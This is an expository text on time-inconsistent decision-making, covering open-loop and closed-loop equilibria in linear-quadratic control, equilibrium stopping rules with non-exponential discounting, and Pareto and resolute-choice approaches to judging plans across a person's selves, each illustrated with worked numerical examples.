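The general existence theorems for continuous time do not cover an investor who chooses how many shares to hold. Researchers can still solve her problem if it has a linear-quadratic form, in which the state responds linearly to the action and the costs are squares. With one state variable X and one action u, the state follows

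dX = (AX + Bu + b) ds + (CX + Du + σ) dW,

where dW is a random shock. If D is not zero, the action affects volatility. The solution is usually an action that is linear in the state, so solving the problem means finding a few coefficients for each date.

Hu, Jin and Zhou (2015), in *Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Linear–Quadratic Control*, study a person who, in state x, wants to minimise

½E[∫ (QX² + Ru²) ds + GX_T²] − ½h(E[X_T])² − (μ₁x + μ₂)E[X_T].

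Q, R and G are ordinary weights on squared states and actions. The h term makes preferences inconsistent because it contains the square of an expectation, and a later self forms that expectation after seeing more of the shocks. The μ₁ term does so because the value it gives to a higher final state depends on the current state.

### What follows a departure

Hu and his co-authors proposed their open-loop equilibrium for such problems in 2012. A control u* gives an action for every date and every history of outside shocks. The self at date t may add an amount v to its action for a short time ε, after which the action returns to u*. The control is an equilibrium if, at every date on the path from a given starting state, the resulting change in cost, divided by ε, is never negative in the limit as ε shrinks to zero.

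The closed-loop definition uses the same short interval, but a departure has different consequences. Wang (2018), in *Equilibrium controls in time inconsistent stochastic linear quadratic problems*, captures both cases in one formula. After a departure, the later action is

Θ₁Xᵉ + Θ₂X + φ,

where Xᵉ is the state that results from the departure and X is the state that would have occurred without it. In the closed-loop case Θ₂ is zero, so later selves respond to the state they actually find. In the open-loop case Θ₁ is zero, and they act as if the departure had never happened.

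An open-loop control can therefore vary with the state along the planned path. Someone who watched only that path could not tell whether the person was following an open-loop or a closed-loop equilibrium.

### A backlog over two days

Suppose a person has 33 forms to clear over two days. Clearing them costs her the square of the number she clears each day. Any forms left over will later cost her twice the square of their number. Again let β = ½ and δ = 1. If she clears a forms on the first day and b on the second, and z are left, the first self minimises

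a² + ½b² + z²,

and the second self minimises b² + z². The second self does best by clearing half of what it finds, so that b = z.

In an open-loop equilibrium, the first self takes b as fixed, so any form it leaves undone stays undone. It therefore minimises a² + z² and chooses a = z. All three numbers then equal 11.

In a closed-loop equilibrium, the first self knows that the second will clear half of the forms it leaves. If the first self leaves x forms, b and z are both x/2, and the first self's cost is a² + ⅜x². This cost is lowest when a = ⅜x, so the first self clears 9 forms and leaves 24.

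| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Left over | Cost to the first self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted plan | 8.25 | 16.5 | 8.25 | 272.25 |
| Closed-loop equilibrium | 9 | 12 | 12 | 297 |
| Open-loop equilibrium | 11 | 11 | 11 | 302.5 |

At the open-loop plan, clearing slightly less on the first day saves effort at a rate of 22 per form. If the leftover work stays undone, the added loss is also 22 per form, so the first self has no reason to change the plan. If the second self clears half of it, the added loss is only 16.5 per form, so the first self would rather do less.

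If the first self gave the second day's effort full weight instead of half, the two selves would agree, and both definitions would give 11, 11, 11. The open-loop answer is the same with present bias because the first self can't change b, so its weight on b² makes no difference. Hamaguchi's investor ignored her discount function for consumption for the same reason. The closed-loop answer does depend on this weight, and a first self that gave the second day's effort no weight would clear only 6.6 forms.

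Suppose that overnight either six new forms arrive or clients withdraw six, with equal probability. Both first selves still clear the same number, but the second day's work depends on which happens. Under the open-loop control, the second self clears 14 forms if the pile has grown and 8 if it has shrunk. In each case this is half the pile the second self finds, provided the first self has cleared 11.

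If the first self clears only 10, the control still prescribes clearing 14 or 8 later, whereas a rule of clearing half would prescribe 14.5 or 8.5. Under the control, the later action depends on the clients but not on how much the first self clears.

The rules "clear a third" on the first day and "clear half" on the second can describe the open-loop path, but they are not a closed-loop equilibrium, because a first self that expected the second to clear half would clear only three-elevenths. Li, Ni and Zhang make the same point in *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control* about their general discrete-time model, where open-loop equilibria also have the form of a coefficient times the state.

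### An investor who dislikes variance

The best-known application is an investor who wants high expected final wealth but dislikes its variance. Suppose that cash earns no interest, shares have an expected return m and a volatility σ, and the investor with current wealth x maximises

E[X_T] − (γ/2x) Var(X_T).

The investor's risk aversion, γ/x, falls as her wealth x grows. If it were constant, she would put the same number of dollars into shares whether she had a thousand or a million. Björk, Murgoci and Zhou solved the closed-loop version of the problem with falling risk aversion in 2014. Hu and co-authors solved the open-loop version, taking the dollar amount invested in shares as the action.

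In the open-loop version, consider a self that invests one extra dollar for a short time. It expects to gain m dollars per year on that investment, and later selves will not invest the gain. The extra dollar is risky mainly because it loses money in the same market falls that hurt the rest of her plan. Along the planned path, a market fall also makes later selves hold fewer dollars in shares, so a one-dollar loss lowers expected final wealth by M dollars, where M is above 1. Balancing return against risk gives the share of wealth

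π = m/(γσ²M), with M = 1 + m²τ/(γσ²),

when τ years remain.

In the closed-loop version, later selves invest a fixed share of whatever they find, so they do reinvest part of any gain. The share is

π = (m/σ²)[(1/γ)e^(−A−B) + e^(−B) − 1],

where A and B are the totals of mπ and σ²π² over the remaining years. Since A and B depend on later shares, we have to work backwards from the final date. With m = 6%, σ = 20% and γ = 3, the two formulas give the following shares.

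| Years left | Open-loop, action in dollars | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31% | 20% |
| 10 | 38% | 29% |
| 5 | 43% | 37% |
| Almost none | 50% | 50% |

With 20 years left, the open-loop investor holds more than 1.5 times as much in shares as the closed-loop investor. A closed-loop investor who gains a dollar today knows that her later selves will invest part of it in shares. This raises her expected final wealth but also makes it riskier, and here the risk matters more, so she holds less in shares.

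He and Zhou show that the difference disappears for this kind of investor if the action is the share of wealth invested. The closed-loop share does not depend on wealth, so the closed-loop solution is also an open-loop equilibrium in shares. If risk aversion is constant, the closed-loop dollar amount does not depend on wealth, so the two definitions agree when the action is the dollar amount invested.

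The linear-quadratic form suits an action measured in dollars, because the change in wealth is linear in the number of dollars invested. If the action is the share of wealth invested, the change depends on the product of that share and current wealth.

Fixed dollar amounts seem hard to defend as a description of how an investor expects to behave. Suppose she has $100 and 20 years left, and the open-loop plan is to hold $31 in shares. She puts in all $100 instead, and the market immediately falls by 40%. Had she followed the plan, she would have about $87 and would now hold about $27 in shares. The open-loop control is still $27, but she has only $60, so she would have to expect to keep about 46% of her wealth in shares. Under the closed-loop solution, she would expect to hold 20% of whatever remained.

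### When each kind of equilibrium exists

The backlog example also shows why one kind of equilibrium can exist without the other. Linear-quadratic theory often allows negative weights, which means a person benefits when a squared term is large. It also allows negative actions, so the first self could add forms to the pile.

Suppose first that the first self benefits from the second day's work, so that its cost is a² − 6b² + z². With b fixed, the benefit doesn't affect the first self's choice, and 11, 11, 11 is still an open-loop equilibrium. If the second self will instead clear half of the x forms it finds, the first self's cost is a² − 1.25x². The first self can always lower this cost by adding more forms, so it has no best action and no closed-loop equilibrium exists.

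If the first self instead benefits from leftover forms, with a cost of a² + ½b² − 2z², there is no open-loop equilibrium. With b fixed, each added form raises z by one, so the first self would keep adding forms without limit. In the closed-loop case, the second self clears half of them, which weakens the incentive enough that the first self has a best action, adding 19.8 forms.

The general conditions in discrete time have the same structure. In a closed-loop equilibrium, each self's future cost is a weight, like the ⅜ in the backlog example, times the square of the state it leaves. Riccati equations compute these weights backwards from the last date. Li, Ni and Zhang prove that a linear closed-loop equilibrium exists exactly when one set of these equations has a solution in which no self could lower its cost without limit.

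When the law of motion is the same for every self, open-loop equilibria from every starting point involve two sets of equations. The first gives the actions at which no self gains from a small change. The second checks that larger changes don't help either, holding later actions fixed because later selves don't respond. With several state variables, the weights in the first set form matrices that are generally not symmetric, so it is hard to say in advance when a solution exists.

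If every weight on actions is positive and no weight on states is negative, as is ordinarily the case, there is a unique linear closed-loop equilibrium. Li, Ni and Zhang have no comparable guarantee for open-loop equilibria and recommend checking each case.

One of their numerical examples, with three periods, two state variables and some negative weights, has an open-loop equilibrium but no linear closed-loop equilibrium. The next example changes only the weights that earlier selves put on later actions. This change produces a closed-loop equilibrium and leaves the open-loop equilibrium the same.

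### Combining a rule with a schedule

Ni, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed Equilibrium Solution of Time-Inconsistent Stochastic LQ Problem*, define an equilibrium that combines the two kinds. The action at each date is

ΦX + v,

where Φ is a coefficient that does not depend on the starting state and v is a schedule that does. After a departure, ΦX changes with the state but v stays the same. If Φ is zero, this is an open-loop equilibrium. If v turns out not to depend on the starting state, it is a linear feedback equilibrium, in which later actions follow a rule.

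In the backlog example with the original costs, suppose that the second self clears φ of every extra form it finds, plus or minus a fixed number. We choose the fixed number so that the second self clears half of the pile on the planned path. The first self's best action is then to clear

33(2 − φ)/(6 − φ)

forms. This gives 11 for φ = 0 and 9 for φ = ½. For φ = 1, the first self clears 6.6 forms and leaves 26.4. The second self clears all but 13.2 of what it finds, which is half of the pile if the first self has followed the plan.

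Mixed equilibria can exist when neither an open-loop nor a feedback equilibrium does. Suppose the first self's cost is a² + ½b² − 5z². It now benefits so much from leftover forms that it would add forms without limit, whether the second self clears a fixed number or half of the pile. But if the second self always leaves 13.2 forms, the first self can't change z. It then minimises a² + ½b², and the plan 6.6, 13.2, 13.2 is again an equilibrium. Ni and his co-authors report a larger example in which they constructed ten mixed equilibria, although neither of the other kinds exists from certain starting points.

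The drawback of this flexibility is that the original backlog problem has a different mixed equilibrium for every φ between 0 and 1. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions do not determine Φ, and value this freedom because it lets them treat the two pure kinds together. But most of these equilibria rely on behavior that the second self would not choose. If the first self cleared only 5 forms, the rule with φ = 1 would have the second self clear 14.8 of the remaining 28, although it would prefer 14. The mixed definition allows this because it checks the second self's choice only on the planned path.

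### When the open-loop equilibrium is unique

Games between selves often have many equilibria, but Hu and his co-authors proved that the equilibrium is unique for a class of open-loop problems. Their theorem requires a single state variable, coefficients that are known functions of time, and weights Q, R and G that aren't negative. The system of ordinary differential equations that determines the solution's coefficients must also be solvable. The control built from those coefficients is then the only open-loop equilibrium.

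1. If the self at date t adds v to its action for a time ε, its expected cost changes by about ε(Λv + ½Hv²). H is never negative, so the self has no way to gain only if Λ, its marginal cost of acting, is zero. Hu and his co-authors prove that a control is an equilibrium exactly when this holds at almost every date.
2. Suppose that there is a second equilibrium. Take the marginal value of the state along its path and subtract the value that the known solution's formula would give there. The difference follows a linear equation and is zero at the final date.
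3. Over a short enough stretch before the final date, the size of the difference can be at most half of itself, so it must be zero. Repeating the argument on earlier stretches shows that it is zero at every date.
4. The action in the second equilibrium is therefore the same linear function of the state as in the first. Both start from the same state, so they are identical.

A second theorem covers the investor who dislikes variance. The market's reward for risk may vary randomly, but the interest rate must be a known function of time and the market must be complete, meaning that she can trade every source of risk. A companion paper, *Characterizations of equilibrium controls in time inconsistent mean-field stochastic linear quadratic problems* (Wang, 2018), extends the uniqueness result to some problems in which the state's movement also depends on its expected value.

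Ni and his co-authors prove that, in discrete time, if there is exactly one open-loop equilibrium from a given date and state, there is also exactly one from every later date and every state the person could then be in.

Hu and colleagues regard uniqueness as evidence that a definition is strong enough to be useful, and they argue that their theorems support defining equilibrium over open-loop controls. The investor's problem weakens this argument. Her open-loop equilibrium is unique when the action is measured in dollars, but measuring it in shares gives another open-loop equilibrium with a different path. The theorem therefore determines what she will do only after someone has chosen whether her later holdings stay fixed in dollars or in shares.

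### When the selves agree

Wang finds that when preferences are consistent, closed-loop equilibria reduce to optimal strategies, but open-loop equilibria need not be optimal.

The reason is the same as in the A-B game, where two selves who agreed could be stuck at A, A because the definition tests only one self's change at a time. The same can happen in a linear-quadratic problem.

Suppose a person starts at home and takes two walks along a straight road, each chosen by a different self. She gains half the square of the length of each walk and loses the square of her final distance from home. Both selves have these preferences. If she plans to stay at home both times, neither self wants to change its part of the plan, because a single walk of 10 km gains 50 and loses 100. Staying at home is therefore an open-loop equilibrium, although walking 10 km out and 10 km back would gain 100 and lose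 nothing.

A second self that responded to its position would do best to walk back and continue 10 km past home. Knowing this, the first self would always want to go further, so the problem has no closed-loop equilibrium. It also has no optimal plan, since longer walks are always better.

This problem doesn't arise with ordinary costs, where no combination of actions has a negative weight. The total cost is then convex, so a plan that no single change can improve has the lowest possible cost. In the backlog example with β = 1, for instance, the open-loop equilibrium is the optimal plan. Wang's result still supports the closed-loop definition as the natural extension of optimality, because that definition gives the right answer without extra assumptions when the selves agree.

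### Measuring departures from the rule

He and Zhou's device of letting each self choose how far to depart from its rule works especially well here. Suppose that the rule ΘX + φ is a closed-loop equilibrium, and write the action as

u = ΘX + φ + v.

If we substitute this into the original problem, the shifted problem is also linear-quadratic, because the state equation is still linear in the state and the new action v, and the costs are still quadratic. The rule therefore passes the closed-loop test if v = 0 passes the open-loop test in the shifted problem from every starting state.

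In the backlog example, the second self clears half of the x forms it finds, plus v. Its cost is

(x/2 + v)² + (x/2 − v)² = x²/2 + 2v²,

so v = 0 is best whatever it finds. If the first self clears 9 + v forms and the second self keeps its own v at zero, the first self's cost is 297 + (11/8)v², so zero is again the best choice.

Researchers can use this device to check a proposed closed-loop rule with open-loop methods, but a uniqueness theorem for open-loop controls still doesn't prove that the closed-loop rule is unique. Even if v = 0 is the only open-loop equilibrium of the shifted problem, another closed-loop equilibrium could exist, and it would lead to a different shifted problem.

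## Choosing when to stop

Savers and investors choose an amount at every date. In other problems, such as quitting smoking or selling a house, each self only decides whether to act now or leave the decision to the next self. O'Donoghue and Rabin studied a simple case in which a person must act exactly once, on one of a fixed number of dates. Their two main examples use the same four numbers, with β = ½ and δ = 1.

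### Four Saturdays

A cinema is showing a different film on each of the next four Saturdays, and seeing them is worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to one person, in that order. In the first example, she has to spend one of the Saturdays writing a report and misses that day's film. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday she chooses, so only the missed film matters. In the second example, she can see just one of the films.

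For the report, we start from the last self, which has to write it if no earlier self has.

1. The third self can miss a film worth 8 or leave the report to the last self, which would miss one worth 13. It counts the later loss as 6.5, so it waits.
2. The second self knows this, so it also counts the cost of waiting as 6.5. It would rather miss the film worth 5, and it writes the report.
3. The first self can rely on the second. It counts the loss of 5 as 2.5, which is less than 3, so it waits.

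The sophisticated agent therefore writes the report on the second Saturday. The naive agent keeps putting the report off, expecting to write it the following Saturday, because waiting seems to cost 2.5 instead of 3, then 4 instead of 5, then 6.5 instead of 8, and so she misses the best film.

When she can see only one film, the third self prefers 8 now to 13 a week later, which it counts as 6.5. The second self foresees this and prefers 5 now to half of 8. The first self then prefers 3 now to half of 5, so the sophisticated agent sees the mediocre film. The naive agent expects to wait for the best film but sees the great one on the third Saturday.

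Foresight makes waiting less attractive in both examples. The naive agent compares acting now with acting on the best later date. The sophisticated agent compares acting now with waiting until the date when she will actually act, which can't be better than the best later date by her present preferences. She therefore never acts later than the naive agent, whatever the costs and rewards. Present bias tends to make people put off immediate costs for too long, so acting sooner helps. It also makes them take immediate rewards too soon, so acting even earlier usually hurts.

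O'Donoghue and Rabin judge the outcomes by a long-run view that weights all dates equally. By this standard, the sophisticated agent always does at least as well as the naive one when costs are immediate. When rewards are immediate, she can do worse, but she can also do better by foreseeing and avoiding a later temptation with a large delayed cost.

A small bias can do great harm if it affects many decisions. Suppose that β = 0.9, there are 50 dates, and the cost of a task starts at 1 and grows by 10% per date. The naive agent always prefers to wait one more date and ends up doing the task on the last date, at a cost of 107. The sophisticated agent does it on the second date, at a cost of 1.1. If the same numbers are rewards, the naive agent waits until date 49 and gets 97. The sophisticated agent takes 1 on the first date because she knows that each later self would take the reward at once.

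Foresight can even make a person with present bias act earlier than someone without it would. In another of their examples, a person's paper is worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 if she writes it on Saturday or Sunday. The sport she would miss is worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Without present bias, she would write the paper on Saturday. A sophisticated agent with present bias knows that on Saturday she would put the paper off until Sunday, so she writes it on Friday.

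Partial naivety does not always lead to behavior between that of the sophisticated and naive agents. Sarver considers a person in the report example who expects her later selves to have a β above ½. If she expects 0.62, she thinks the second self would wait and the third would write the report. Missing the great film on the third Saturday counts as 4 to her now, so she writes the report on the first Saturday, earlier than either the sophisticated or the naive agent. If she expects 0.625 or more, she waits until the last Saturday.

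The sophisticated agent's choice also depends on the number of dates. She writes the report on the second Saturday if there are two or four Saturdays, but on the first if there are three. Sarver thinks such alternating patterns may be unrealistic and notes that a 2009 model by Carroll and co-authors, with uncertainty and no last period, gives a constant threshold instead. *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026) proposes a different definition of equilibrium, under which the equilibrium changes monotonically with the time horizon but sometimes disagrees with Strotz's solution.

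### Improving a rule in rounds

Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015), in *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*, find equilibria by repeatedly improving a stopping rule, so they don't need a last self to start from. They begin with any stopping rule, and each self revises its own choice, assuming that all later selves will follow that rule. A self stops if stopping now is better than continuing until the rule next prescribes stopping, continues if stopping now is worse, and follows the rule if the two are equally good. These choices form a new rule, and the process repeats. A rule is an equilibrium if this process leaves it unchanged.

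We can try this on the report, starting from the naive rule of writing it only on the last Saturday. The first self compares 3 with 6.5 and the second compares 5 with 6.5, so both would write it. The third compares 8 with 6.5 and waits. In the next round, the first self waits because it sees that the second will write the report. This gives the sophisticated rule, which further rounds don't change.

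In continuous time, there is a simple reason to expect the process to settle down, which He and Zhou explain informally. Consider a self well inside the region where the current rule stops. If it waits for an instant, the next self stops, so the two options are equally good and it keeps the rule. Except at the edges of the region, a round can therefore add places to stop but can't remove any. (The report has separate dates, which is why the first Saturday could be added and then removed.)

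Huang and Nguyen-Huu prove convergence for discount functions with λ(s)λ(t) ≤ λ(s + t). This condition holds whenever people are more patient about more distant delays. The starting rule must also keep all its stopping places in the first round, as the naive rule does. They interpret each round as one more level of reasoning about later selves, so a person's initial habits determine which equilibrium she reaches.

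One example is a company whose value moves randomly without a trend, and which the government rescues whenever the value reaches zero. The owner multiplies the proceeds of a sale s years from now by 1/(1 + s). Her best plan today is to sell when the value reaches √(1 + s), a threshold that rises over time as her discount rate falls. But each later self measures s from her own present, so the naive owner sells when the value reaches 1. An owner who foresees this would rather sell immediately at any value between 0.922 and 1 than wait for 1. One round of this reasoning therefore lowers the threshold to 0.922, which is an equilibrium. Every threshold from 0 to 0.946 is also an equilibrium.

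### Why stopping at once always passes

A threshold of 0 means selling at once, whatever the company is worth. In continuous time, stopping at once at every value is always an equilibrium by this definition, because a self that waits for an instant is followed by one that stops, and so never gains by waiting. The test can detect when a self would rather stop than continue, because stopping ends the problem, but it can miss when a self would rather continue than stop. In discrete time it does not miss this, because waiting lasts a whole period.

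Some odd rules can pass the test. Huang and Nguyen-Huu describe a smoker whose cost of quitting grows by about 65% a year. If she never quits, she bears the cost at the end of her life. If a cost s years away has weight 1/(1 + s), she always prefers to quit a year later, so a naive smoker never quits. After one round of improvement, she quits at once if she has more than 2.51 years left, and this rule passes the test. Yet any self that quits would prefer to wait a month and have its successor quit, because the cost would rise by only 4% while its weight would fall by 8%.

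In *Equilibrium concepts for time-inconsistent stopping problems in continuous time*, Bayraktar, Zhang and Zhou (2019) call a rule that passes the instant-by-instant test a mild equilibrium. The weak and strong equilibria of continuous-time control also have versions for stopping, in which a self can wait for a short interval, and the smoker's rule is neither a weak nor a strong equilibrium.

Their two-state model shows how the definitions differ. Suppose a house sells for 100 in a good market, and a bad market turns good at an average rate of once a year. The owner again weights a sale t years ahead by 1/(1 + t).

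| Price in a bad market | Selling at once in either market | Waiting for a good market |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | Mild equilibrium only | Equilibrium, and the best one |
| Between 50 and 59.6 | Weak and strong equilibrium | Equilibrium, and the best one |
| Above 59.6 | Equilibrium, and the best one | Not an equilibrium |

At a price of 55, an owner who expects her successors to sell has no reason to wait briefly. A short delay costs her 55 per year, because her discount rate starts at 100%, while the chance of a better market is worth only 45 per year. But if her successors will hold out for a good market, waiting is worth 59.6, because her discount rate falls as the wait gets longer.

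An optimal equilibrium is a mild equilibrium that gives every self, in every state, at least as much as any other mild equilibrium does. In *A Time-Inconsistent Dynkin Game*, Huang and Zhou (2021) link this concept to Strotz's goal of choosing the best plan that one will actually follow. They say it is rare in game theory for one equilibrium to be at least as good as all the others for every player. But for stopping problems with one decision-maker, *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems* (2017) proved that an optimal equilibrium exists in discrete time, and *Optimal Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems in Continuous Time* (2017) extended the result.

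The company example shows why the selves can agree. An owner who finds the value at 0.9 would rather wait for 0.946 than sell. An earlier self discounts the same wait less because it is further off, so it also wants the later self to wait. The highest equilibrium threshold, 0.946, is therefore best for all the selves. The naive owner's round of improvement gives a threshold of only 0.922, so improving a rule does not always lead to the best equilibrium.

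Bayraktar and colleagues proved that an optimal equilibrium is also strong when the state jumps between finitely or countably many values. *Equilibria of Time-inconsistent Stopping for One-dimensional Diffusion Processes* (2022) shows that when the state moves continuously, an optimal equilibrium is always weak, and the one with the smallest stopping region is strong under a modest assumption. Choosing an optimal mild equilibrium therefore also addresses the objection that the mild test is too lenient.

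Bayraktar and colleagues also build the optimal equilibrium directly. They first mark the states where stopping beats waiting whatever later selves do, and then repeat the comparison knowing that later selves will stop in the marked states. In one example, the payoffs in four states are 10, 40, 46 and 100. They mark 40 and 100 in the first round. At 46, waiting would be worth 46.46 if later selves always held out for 100. But a later self that reaches 40 will stop, which lowers the value of waiting to 45.52, so they mark 46 in the second round.

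He and Zhou describe a gambler who can make ten even $1 bets. At the start, she plans to make the tenth bet if she has won the first nine, because she overweights the small probability of winning all ten. After nine wins, the chance of winning the tenth is one-half, which she doesn't overweight, so she may prefer to stop. In a continuous-time model of such preferences, Ebert and Strack considered rules that stop at an upper or a lower limit. Under reasonable assumptions, the only equilibrium among these rules is never to start gambling.

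### A problem with no equilibrium

The usual way to solve a stopping problem is to guess a threshold, calculate the value of waiting for it, and then adjust the threshold until this value and the payoff from stopping meet there with the same slope. In *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules*, Tan, Wei and Zhou (2018) showed that this smooth-fit method can give the wrong answer when the discount rate is not constant.

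Suppose that a firm can pay 100 to close a project. The project's yearly loss moves randomly without a trend, with a volatility σ of 20%. The firm wants to minimise its expected discounted cost, and its discount function is the average of two exponential ones, with rates of 4% and 60%. For each rate r, let α = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²), which gives 2 and 6. The smooth-fit threshold is

100 × (average of α) / (average of (α − 1)/r) = 100 × 4/16.67 = 24.

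Closing the project when it loses 24 a year is not an equilibrium, however, and neither is any other rule.

1. Over a short delay, the firm's discount rate is the average of 4% and 60%, so postponing the payment of 100 is worth 32 a year. No self will close the project while it loses less than that.
2. Take the lowest loss at which any self closes the project. A self just below this level must not expect waiting to cost more than 100, or it would close the project too. This is possible only if the level is at most 24.
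3. Never closing the project is not an equilibrium either, because a self that faced a very large loss would rather pay the 100.

With a single discount rate, the smooth-fit threshold is always high enough to pass the first step. It also passes when the two rates are 4% and 24%, where the threshold is 16 and postponing the payment is worth 14 a year. Tan and colleagues prove that in this problem the smooth-fit method either gives an equilibrium or shows that none exists, so it is still useful if we check its answer. Their proof covers only rules that either stop or continue with certainty in each state, and they leave open whether randomising would help.

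This doesn't contradict the theorems about optimal equilibria, which concern rewards received on stopping. An earlier self wants later selves to wait patiently for a reward but to take on a burden sooner than they would like. In the report example, the selves resolved this conflict by acting on alternate dates. The firm's selves can't take turns because their rule can depend only on the current loss.

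### When someone else also decides

A stopping problem can be time-inconsistent even without unusual discounting. *Stackelberg stopping games* (2025) studies a leader who chooses when to stop, knowing that a follower will respond. In an example with three dates, the leader's best plan at date 0 is to stop at date 2, but at date 1 she would rather stop immediately. The paper looks for a subgame-perfect equilibrium among the leader's selves.

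Huang and Zhou consider two firms that each hope the other will give in and accept worse terms. Each firm needs a rule that its later selves will follow, given the other firm's rule. A firm that is less impatient than its rival always gets its way, while one that is much more impatient has to give in.

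## Whether one person's selves should act as rivals

Two firms in a standoff are separate decision-makers, but a saver's selves share a memory and a bank account, so it is less obvious that each should act only on its own preferences. Strotz wrote, "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and concluded that asking what is best for that individual raises the same difficulties as comparing the welfare of different people.

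### Judging a plan when the selves disagree

Economists usually judge policies by people's own preferences, a principle called consumer sovereignty. Strotz thought it had no meaning here, because it doesn't tell us which date's preferences to use. If a person sets up an irrevocable trust and later tries to revoke it, respecting her wishes could mean either enforcing the trust or dissolving it.

Strotz trusted a person to divide resources among future dates as well as the state could, provided that none of those dates was close. He therefore suggested letting her bind herself to a saving plan that began in a couple of years, but he worried about decisions that brought immediate pleasure but left her worse off later. In the 12-unit example, his suggestion would let the first self lock away 3 units for the third period, because both later periods are equally remote from its own interests. It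 would not support the first self's decision to eat 6 units. The suggestion still overrules the second self, and Strotz thought the ethical questions were "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

A more cautious standard is to approve a change only if it is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes some self better off and none worse off. This standard doesn't rank the precommitted plan 6, 3, 3 above the equilibrium 6, 4, 2, or the reverse, because the second self prefers the equilibrium while the first prefers the plan. But it does rank 5, 4, 3 above the equilibrium, since all three selves would be better off.

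| Amounts eaten | First self's utility | Second self's utility | Third self's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3 | 2.85 | 1.94 | 1.10 |
| 5, 4.67, 2.33 | 2.80 | 1.96 | 0.85 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 2.83 | 1.73 | 0.69 |

Under 5, 4, 3, the first self eats one unit less than under 6, 4, 2, and the third self eats one more. The first self loses 0.18 from eating less and gains 0.20 from the larger last meal, so it prefers 5, 4, 3. But if it left 7 units, the second self would eat 4.67 of them, and the first self likes that outcome least of the three, so it eats 6. A personal rule backed by punishment can't help here, because the third self has no way to punish the second.

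### A problem in which nobody acts

Zhang (2023), in *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?*, constructed a more extreme case in continuous time. Its only equilibrium is to do nothing, although another plan is better for every self before the final instant.

Time runs from 0 to 1, and at every instant the person chooses an action α between −1 and 1. Let Y be the sum of all the actions still to come. Each action adds cαY to the person's loss, where c is a positive weight, and each self wants to minimise the total loss from its own date to the end. A self can't change the later actions, so its best choice is −1 if Y is positive and 1 if Y is negative.

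1. Doing nothing is an equilibrium. If all later actions are zero, a self that acts for a short interval pays ½c times the square of its total action, which is never negative. It can't gain by acting.
2. There is no other equilibrium. Y is zero at the final instant. Working backwards, Y could become positive only if selves with a positive Y ahead of them added to it, but those selves choose −1 and pull it back towards zero. The same argument rules out a negative Y.
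3. To build the better plan, divide time into stretches, each half as long as the one before: from 0 to ½, from ½ to ¾, and so on. For the first three-quarters of each stretch, c is 1 and the plan sets α = 1. For the last quarter, c is 6 and the plan sets α = −1.
4. Y then stays positive until the end. In the first stretch, the person pays 15/128 while α = 1 and gains 18/128 while α = −1, for a net gain of 3/128. Every later stretch brings a quarter of the gain of the one before it, so the self at date 0 gains 1/32 in total.
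5. Every later self before the end also gains. A self that starts partway through a stretch has either fewer costs ahead of it and all of the gains, or only gains until the next stretch begins.

Zhang concludes that following the equilibrium would be unwise. Players in a prisoner's dilemma may fail to cooperate because they don't trust each other, but he sees no reason for one person to distrust her own future selves. He proposes that a good strategy should be time consistent and leave no possible Pareto improvement, but leaves its exact definition to future work.

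One reply is that the person won't follow the better plan. Whenever the plan calls for α = 1, the self in charge has a positive Y ahead of it and would rather choose −1. This is true three-quarters of the time. At date 0, choosing −1 instead of 1 for a short time ε lowers that self's cost by about ε. The selves would all benefit from a way to trust each other, but they don't gain one just by knowing this.

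In another of Zhang's problems, the person at every date wants to do nothing now and more the further ahead she looks, at the rate 2s for a time s from now. Her cost is the gap between what she wants and what she does, added up over the remaining time. Zhang uses this problem to show that naive behavior, which here means never acting, can be worse for every self than another plan. But a sophisticated person would also do nothing, because each self controls only the present. If the remaining time is L, the cost of doing nothing is L². If she instead acted at each date at a rate equal to the time then remaining, every self's cost would be a sixth lower.

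### Efficiency among many people

The Pareto standard can give a different answer when applied to many people at one date instead of to one person's selves. Luttmer and Mariotti (2005), in *Efficiency and Equilibrium when Preferences are Time-Inconsistent*, study an economy in which consumers trade one-period bonds over three periods. The total amount of goods in each period is fixed, so consumers can move goods between themselves but not between periods.

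If all consumers discount the same way, any division of goods that is efficient for their first-period selves remains efficient for their second-period selves. Present bias therefore gives them no reason to agree unanimously on a new division in period 2.

Markets reach such a division if everyone has the same power utility function, but Luttmer and Mariotti prove that markets almost never do if utility functions lie outside a class that includes power utility. The reason is that, in the modified Euler equation, how much a first-period self values savings depends on C′, the share of an extra unit that its successor will eat. With the same power utility, C′ is the same for everyone. Otherwise it usually differs between rich and poor, so their first-period selves value future goods differently even though they face the same interest rate. Some other division would then make all of them better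 off.

Many economic models of present bias assume power utility, which is part of why their markets look efficient. But this efficiency is measured only by first-period preferences, so it doesn't show whether one person's plan is good for all her selves.

### Resolving to keep a plan

Zhang's complaint has an older counterpart in philosophy. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) argues that under the usual theory a person cannot coordinate with her later selves and can only predict what they will do and adjust to it. He traces this to an assumption called separability, which requires a person partway through a plan to choose as she would if she faced the remaining options for the first time. A second self that finds 7 units must therefore decide what to do with them without considering why they are there.

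The three rows of the food table have the same structure as McClennen's simplest example. A naive person who adopts the plan 5, 4, 3 ends up with 5, 4.67, 2.33. A sophisticated person settles for 6, 4, 2. A resolute person adopts 5, 4, 3 and keeps to it. She doesn't need a locked box to enforce the plan, and McClennen would count this as an advantage because enforcement uses resources and takes away freedom.

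Each way of choosing has a drawback. In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek compares them using three conditions from McClennen's earlier work and explains that a person with shifting preferences can't always meet all three.

| Way of choosing | Condition it violates |
|---|---|
| Naive | A plan she accepts remains acceptable while she carries it out. |
| Sophisticated | She reaches the same outcome whether she decides step by step or all at once. |
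| Resolute | She treats the remaining options as if she faced them for the first time. |

The second self would rather eat 4.67 units than the planned 4. McClennen and David Gauthier argue that it should still keep to the plan, because being rational means following the method of deliberation that serves a person best, even if some of the actions it recommends are not the best ones available. If the second self always took two-thirds of what it found, the first self would leave only 6 units, so the second self is better off as someone who keeps the plan.

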